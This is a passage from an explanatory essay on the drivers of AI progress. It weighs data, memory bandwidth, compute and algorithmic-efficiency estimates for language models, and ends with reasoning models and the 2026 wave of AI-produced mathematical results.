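Training data also takes up storage, but in image recognition, collecting the photographs and labeling them correctly was harder than storing them. The 2012 ImageNet training set had 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. At 256 × 256 pixels and three bytes per pixel, they fill 236 GB uncompressed, almost exactly the size of the 2005 checkers database.

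AlexNet, the network that won that year's contest, needed so many images because it had 60 million adjustable connection strengths, and a network of that size can memorise a small collection. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, notes that an earlier standard collection had only about 10,000 images. AlexNet's designers also trained it on up to 2,048 randomly cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph. Storing every version would have taken about 370 TB, so the program generated them as needed.

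Alexander Wissner-Gross argued in Edge in 2016 that data of this kind, more than methods, had held back AI. He compared the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind six well-known results:

| Result | Year | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition at human level | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
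| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies photographs at near-human level | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games at human level | 2015 | 23 | 2 |

On average, the algorithms were 18 years old and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that suitable methods are often published before anyone has assembled the right data.

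Two of the six are poor examples. Deep Blue had a dataset of 700,000 grandmaster games, but its strength came mainly from search and a hand-tuned scoring formula. The Atari "dataset" was a set of games for the program to play, so it supplied no recorded examples. Removing both hardly changes the averages, which become 18 years and two years.

The way he dates the algorithms is a bigger problem. Each system used what he calls a variant of an old algorithm, but he counts from the original. DeepMind's Atari system combined an old algorithm with a deep neural network, and DeepMind first published that combination in 2013. So the method was two years old in 2015, the same age as the data.

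A short gap between a dataset and a result also doesn't show that the dataset was the last thing missing. Researchers often collect data because they are ready to use it, as Google did for translation. Teams tend to use recent computers, so comparing dates in the same way would probably make processors look as decisive as data. And a list of successes leaves out large datasets that led to nothing notable.

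Self-play is a better test because it needs no collected data. AlphaGo Zero and the poker and Stratego programs all generated their own training data. These programs account for a large part of the cluster of results in games, and a shortage of recorded examples cannot explain their timing. In such cases, computing power can be used to generate the data, as long as the rules are exact enough to simulate.

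The case for data is much stronger for photographs and speech, where no such rules exist. When Karpathy gave the 1989 digit-reading network more images, its errors fell by a third without any new method. Data could also help explain why results in different fields came at about the same time, because the growth of the web gave several fields more data. Web pages supplied the text for Google's translation system, and Wikipedia supplied much of Watson's.

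Wissner-Gross also suggested in 2016 that the algorithms and hardware needed to pass standardised exams might already exist, with only the right data missing. Language models passed such exams within seven years, but GPT-4 used a network design from 2017 and about 11,000 times as much training compute as AlphaGo.

### Fitting a network into a graphics card

A trained network can take up very little space compared with a table of positions. Jones's network for perfect play on a 9×9 Hex board fits in 2 MB, at four bytes for each connection strength. This small size is a major reason why learning let programs improve without the growth in storage that endgame databases require.

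Training a network takes more memory than storing the finished one. AlexNet's 60 million connection strengths take up only 240 MB, but training also has to keep every layer's output for each image in the current batch until backpropagation has traced the errors back. AlexNet trained on graphics cards with 3 GB of memory each. According to lecture notes from Imperial College London, the network didn't fit on one card, which is why diagrams of it show two parallel halves.

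Graphics card memory and training time were the two main limits on AlexNet's size. The size limit also mattered for accuracy, because removing any one of the five layers that detect visual patterns made the results worse, even though none of them held more than 1% of the network's connection strengths. Still, the designers got past the memory limit by using a second card, so memory affected the network's design more than the date of the breakthrough. Programmers later trained networks too large for a card's memory by moving intermediate results to the computer's main memory and bringing them back when needed.

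### Why moving data now limits speed more than arithmetic

Enough memory doesn't help much if data reaches the processor too slowly. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports that over 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of hardware rose 60,000-fold, while the rate at which main memory can deliver data rose only 100-fold and the speed of links between chips 30-fold. Those figures correspond to doubling every 15 months for arithmetic, every three years for memory speed and every four years for links.

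Fetching a small share of the data from slow memory can delay the whole calculation. Suppose a processor must process 100 numbers, one per step. It has 80 in its fast memory and must fetch the other 20 from main memory. If each fetch takes ten steps, the fetches take 200 steps, and the processor is idle for at least half that time. Doubling its arithmetic speed would not make the calculation finish sooner.

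The solution is to do more work with each number before fetching the next. A network handling a single image uses most of the connection strengths in its final layers only once. If it handles 100 images together, it can fetch each strength once and use it 100 times. This reuse makes neural networks better suited to modern chips than programs that mostly look things up. Schaeffer and his colleagues met the same imbalance when they returned to their checkers databases in 2001. Processors had improved more than disks, so some steps once limited by calculation were now limited by how fast data could be read.

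Different parts of computing hardware therefore improved at different rates. Over the 20 years that *AI and Memory Wall* covers, a program limited by memory speed could have become about 100 times faster, while one limited by arithmetic could have become up to 60,000 times faster. Methods that replace look-ups with calculation, such as deep learning, gained the most. Estimates of progress that use peak arithmetic speed overstate how much better chips helped other methods.

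The problem has grown as researchers spread models over many chips. *Co-Fabric* (2026) describes slow data supply as the main limit on the performance of large AI systems, with processors spending a growing share of their time waiting for data. The delays can start in disks, main memory or the memory attached to each chip. According to *AI+HW 2035* (2026), once a model runs across many chips, the speed of the links between them and the need to coordinate them become the main constraints. Doubling the number of chips doubles the system's peak arithmetic speed, but the system gets twice as much done only if the links can carry data fast enough.

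## What drove the language-model results of 2022 to 2026

Researchers have compared old and new chess programs on equal hardware, but they can't do the same for language models because no company has trained a network of 2012 design on a 2023 budget. They have had to use published records and small experiments to estimate what such a network would have achieved. Their estimates of how much better methods reduced the compute needed range from less than a hundredfold to more than ten thousandfold. Much of the disagreement arises because they considered models of different sizes.

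### Measuring an efficiency gain

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Researchers score its predictions with the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a one-in-four chance would have a loss of 1.39. Some loss is unavoidable because text is not fully predictable.

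Researchers measure a new method's efficiency gain by comparing how much training compute the old and new methods need to reach the same loss. Hernandez and Brown used a similar comparison, based on accuracy on photographs.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the gain mainly from published results. They fitted a formula to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023:

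loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of adjustable connection strengths in the network, *D* is the amount of training text, and *E* is the unavoidable error. The other two terms shrink as the network and its training text grow. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act like a larger network and more text, and that both effects grow at a steady rate each year. They then looked for the rates that best fitted the data.

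Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a range of 2 to 22 months in the published version. The central estimate implies that algorithmic efficiency rose about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while training compute grew about a millionfold. Compute therefore supplied 6 of the combined 10.3 orders of magnitude, or 58%. In a second calculation, which averages how much each factor reduces the error, compute accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement.

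The 22,000-fold saving is a yearly rate extended over nine years. Ho and colleagues note that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold saving. The fit also assumes that all laboratories are equally good at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho describes Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could lead the fit to overstate the true rate by as much as a factor of nine. Ho calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

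### Why the best methods save more on larger models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They started with a small modern transformer. Google researchers introduced this network design in 2017, and it lets each word in a text draw directly on any earlier word. The main older design, the LSTM, reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary.

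Researchers replaced the transformer's modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the change from an LSTM to a transformer, reduced it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the effects of the improvements partly overlapped.

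The tests left out three other improvements: better training text, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and networks that use only some of their parts for each piece. Adding generous estimates for these from other studies brings the total to about 76-fold, still 290 times too small.

Those tests used very little compute, about 10¹⁵ operations. The researchers next trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes to see whether the gap between them changed. They took 1.9 as the unavoidable loss and fitted a curve to the rest. The remaining loss was proportional to *C*^−0.093 for transformers and *C*^−0.067 for LSTMs, where *C* is training compute.

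The difference between these exponents looks small, but it makes the transformer's advantage grow with scale. To get within 3.4 of the unavoidable loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. To get within 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. On the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by

10^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 2.4

A second improvement, a better split of compute between network size and training text, also mattered more at scale. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised developers to use most of any extra compute for a larger network. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times more compute would make the network 29 times larger and the training text only 3.5 times longer. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that both should grow about equally, or about tenfold each in this example. The older rule did little harm at the sizes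 OpenAI had tested, but it wasted more compute as models grew.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their estimate for a typical notable model of 2023:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of network size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
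| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The reconstructed total is 6.5 times smaller than the full 22,000-fold gain. The real shortfall is probably larger, because Gundlach and colleagues treat the 22,000-fold gain as covering 2012 to 2023, although Ho and colleagues calculated it from 2014. At the 2.83-fold annual rate that Gundlach and colleagues quote, eleven years would give a gain of about 93,000-fold, 28 times the reconstructed total.

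### Progress without new inventions

If this is right, measured "algorithmic progress" can continue for years after the last invention. Suppose developers keep using the same transformer design but train it with more compute every year. Their models would become more efficient relative to an LSTM every year, even though they were no more efficient than the previous year's transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the growth in efficiency comes entirely from the choice of comparison. Mixture-of-experts transformers use only part of the network for each piece of text. As training runs get larger, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

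At 10¹⁶ operations, a scale that anyone with a few graphics cards can reach, the total gain from better methods may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law alone gives in ten years. At the scale of leading models, however, methods seem to have improved much faster than chips. In chess, too, better programs saved the most compute at playing strengths that no 1995 computer could reach.

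Some of this credit still belongs to the transformer itself. According to the fitted curves, a developer who stayed with LSTMs would have needed over a thousand times more compute to match a 2023 transformer. Growing budgets made it worthwhile to invent the transformer, which in turn made the larger budgets worth spending.

Scale also makes good methods hard to recognise. Epoch AI recounts that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, told interviewers that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". An idea can also fail on a small model but work on a larger one, so a laboratory with little compute might discard it. Compute therefore helps determine which methods researchers find, as well as how much computing those methods save.

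The weak point in this argument is that the experiments were small. Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million connection strengths. With 40 pieces of text for each one, training it took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the table extends the curves to more than 60,000 times as much computation. Raising or lowering the gap between the two exponents by a quarter gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves stay fixed at 10¹⁶ operations. With a less favourable way of varying the curves, the range is 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold.

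The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in all these versions. The broad conclusion is therefore much more reliable than the figure of 3,360, but it depends on LSTMs improving more slowly with scale. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers but very little time on large LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap.

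### Better text counted as better methods

An efficiency gain can also come from better training text. The method of Ho and colleagues can't distinguish this from a gain in how much a network learns from the same text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better text accounts for most of the gain.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models with different combinations of published training methods and public text collections, taking one of each from several years between 2019 and 2025. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, and its makers trained a program to select text that improves a model's performance.

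At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and the newer methods reduced it 3.7-fold. The two reductions overlap a good deal. Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate reductions would give 44-fold.

These results are good evidence that data mattered for small models, but they may exaggerate its importance for large ones. A small network has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one needs so much text that its developers can't be as selective. The ten tests that Patel and Han used were also fairly easy, and most were multiple-choice questions in English. Training on a collection rich in computer code or scientific papers would do little to raise scores on them.

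Patel and Han also doubt that saving compute was the main benefit of better methods. As networks grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. Many of the improvements since 2019 prevent these failures, which lets developers use more compute. Measuring efficiency on a small model doesn't capture this benefit, because the small model would have trained successfully without them.

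### An estimate from many benchmarks

Prediction error is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Tests of practical skills, known as benchmarks, have a different problem: models soon score close to 100% on them, so few remain useful for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using results from 179 models. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

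1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*c* − *d*)))

where *c* is the model's ability, *d* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Since many models took several of the same tests, the scores are enough to estimate every *c*, *d* and *a* together.

To estimate how much ability comes from compute alone, the researchers then studied three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the models differ in size but share the same methods and data. On average, multiplying compute by *x* added 0.168 × ln *x* to ability. Among leading models, ability rose by 0.297 a year on top of the gains from compute. Better methods and data therefore raised ability as much each year as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

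This estimate depends heavily on which model family is used. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold gain per year and the Llama 3.1 models a 20-fold gain, while the full range of uncertainty runs from no gain to 50-fold. The calculation also assumes that better methods help small and large models equally, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute. The Rosetta Stone paper says there wasn't enough data to test this assumption.

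A few other estimates suggest a gain of three- or fourfold a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that some measure the cost of training a model and others the cost of running one. Running costs can fall because developers train small models to copy large ones, even if the cost of training the best model stays the same.

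### Differences between developers

If secret methods mattered most, some companies should get much better results than others from the same compute. Mertens and colleagues, who found that compute explains most of the performance of the best models, also found that the identity of the developer explained 14 to 18% of the differences in scores on their main test.

Developers differed widely in how much compute their models needed to reach the same score. Microsoft's models did as well as models from small developers that used 60 times as much compute, whereas DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold. Even within one company, some models could be 41 times as efficient as others. These factors are large partly because scores rise slowly with compute. Ten times the compute multiplied a model's odds of a correct answer by only 2.2, so a fairly modest lead in score corresponds to a large lead in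 efficiency.

Some of that efficiency may come from uncounted compute. Companies often train a small model on text written by a larger one, and the usual figures leave out the larger model's compute. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, a small model kept 97% of a larger one's ability with 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI also cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what such artificial text can do.

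Mertens and colleagues found that developers' secret methods made little difference among the leading models. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the total improvement was 2.5 on a log-odds scale. Extra compute contributed 2.9, methods shared across the field 0.7, and the developer's secret methods 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency by OpenAI's standards subtracted 1.3. If Epoch AI's lower estimate of the growth in compute is right, compute contributed about 1.9, which is still more than shared and secret methods combined.

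Among the major developers, the minimum compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold in about two years. Shared and private methods contributed about equally to this drop. Methods therefore explain much more of the progress in smaller models that match last year's abilities than of the progress in record-breaking ones.

The study covers models released up to March 2025 but excludes ten that were trained to reason at length. When those ten are included, progress among the leading models depends less on training compute. Most leading models released since March 2025 have also been trained to reason at length.

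### Reasoning: a second use of compute

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text. Late that year, OpenAI's o1 showed that reinforcement learning and more computing time for each answer could also improve results a great deal.

In outline, a model training on a mathematics problem with a known answer writes many attempted solutions, and a program checks which end in the right answer. Training then adjusts the network so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely. After many problems, the model writes longer solutions, tries alternatives and corrects some of its own mistakes. This takes more compute for each answer, and users can often choose how much to use.

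Reinforcement learning is decades old, but it began to work for training language models to reason only in 2024. Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that earlier language models were too weak to learn from it. A model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts gives the training process 50 successes in every 1,000 attempts, while one that succeeds once in a million attempts gives it almost nothing. On this account, reasoning is another method whose value depends on scale, because ordinary training first had to produce a fairly good model.

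Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises an estimate that, on some benchmarks, reasoning improved models as much as the transformer had. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same work for a gain equal to using about ten times more compute in ordinary training, though each answer from a reasoning model costs much more to produce.

SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all started from the same model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months OpenAI's gains came from later training and extra compute for reinforcement learning rather than from a larger initial training run. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. Total training compute is therefore a worse guide to how models rank after 2024 than it was before.

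Gains in reasoning depended on hardware as well as method. Once the method worked, developers improved it by using more compute both to train models and to generate answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, but that larger initial training runs still help.

Ho and colleagues found that progress on their combined scale of benchmarks almost doubled in speed from about April 2024. The timing roughly fits the arrival of reasoning models but is several months too early for o1. Their test for acceleration is also fairly unreliable, since it produced false positives in 38% of simulated histories that had no acceleration.

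### The mathematical results of October and November 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from one unreleased model, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts covered algebra, number theory, logic, topology and theoretical computer science. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), OpenAI linked the same model to its September result on the Navier–Stokes equations.

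International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the best-known results. OpenAI reported a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns which problems computers can solve even approximately, and an answer to a question in operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. It also reported a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Six weeks later, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the full hypothesis.

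OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI used one fixed procedure for most results, with an average of about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. The exceptions included the result related to the Riemann hypothesis.

OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts over a wrong sign and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). At that point, about 42% of the main results had proofs that a computer could check. Errors on this scale barely change the size of the cluster.

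Cheaper hardware cannot have caused this burst by itself. Only about ten months passed between the Olympiad gold medals of 2025 and the first major research results of 2026. If performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, it grew about 1.4-fold in that time. That is far too little to take a model from school contests to problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

A general model explains the timing much better. Thousands of problems became feasible on the same date because one model on one set of machines could attempt all of them. OpenAI's model needed only a different question to move to a new problem, whereas a chess program needed years of further work before its methods helped with Go.

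The number of problems OpenAI tried also mattered. If each family of results answers one problem, the model succeeded on about one in eleven. If OpenAI had tried 40 problems instead of 4,000, the same model would have produced about four results, and the release would have seemed much less significant. OpenAI said in Free Press Journal that it had widened its tests because the model already did well on existing mathematics benchmarks.

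The date of the burst, October 6, also reflects when OpenAI chose to publish. International Business Times notes that OpenAI had already announced in September that the model had solved more than 100 open problems, without naming them. The solutions therefore came over a longer period than the single date suggests.

The timing objection remains, because the problems must have differed greatly in difficulty. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that cheaper hardware, higher spending and better methods together have the same effect as multiplying compute by about ten each year. At that rate, a problem that needs 1,000 times as much compute as another becomes feasible three years later. With hardware alone, improving 1.5-fold a year, the gap would be 17 years.

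Run-time compute can remove even the three-year gap. A laboratory that uses three hours of computing on a typical problem can use 3,000 hours on an important one in the same month. The extra hours help only if the model's answers keep improving, rather than stopping after a few seconds. With such a model, longer reasoning lets a laboratory solve problems of very different difficulty at about the same time, as long as it can pay for the computing.

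The average of three hours understates the time the whole project took, because it covers only the published results and leaves out training the model. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, the 4,000 problems took 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family of results.

Other companies had similar results at about the same time. Anthropic had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and ETV Bharat reports that Meta's Muse Spark helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about computing, from both Anthropic and OpenAI. When rivals reach the same level within weeks, the cause is unlikely to be a secret discovery at one of them. Methods known across the field and budgets that grew together are a better explanation.

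Mathematics also suits this kind of training unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof, much as it can tell who has won a game of Go, so developers can generate practice material instead of collecting it. Progress was less even in other fields. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's combined scale for mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

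### What the developers credit

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, divide the yearly growth into 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from higher spending and threefold from better methods. Measured in orders of magnitude, hardware accounts for 17% of the growth, spending for 38% and methods for 45%. If methods improve sixfold a year, as in the central Rosetta Stone estimate, their share rises to 58%.

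Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains from methods largely to many small improvements, while Gundlach and colleagues trace most of them to two large ones. This difference matters for interpreting the 45%, because if the gains come mainly from methods that work better at scale, they would have been much smaller without the growth in spending and hardware, and the three factors are not really separate.

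Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the company's long-run trend in October 2026, and the company credited more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company reported no significant acceleration from AI doing its own research. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes.

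Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu gave a different emphasis in an interview published on November 29, calling the use of AI to help build newer models a major factor in the recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). His statement may be compatible with the October one, since AI could help engineers release models sooner without raising the long-run rate of improvement. The October statement is stronger evidence because the company had compared its progress with a measured trend.

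Laboratories already use compute to train models, answer questions and test new methods. If Kavukcuoglu is right, compute also contributes through AI systems that propose those methods. These systems run on the same chips, so a larger computing budget would allow more research.
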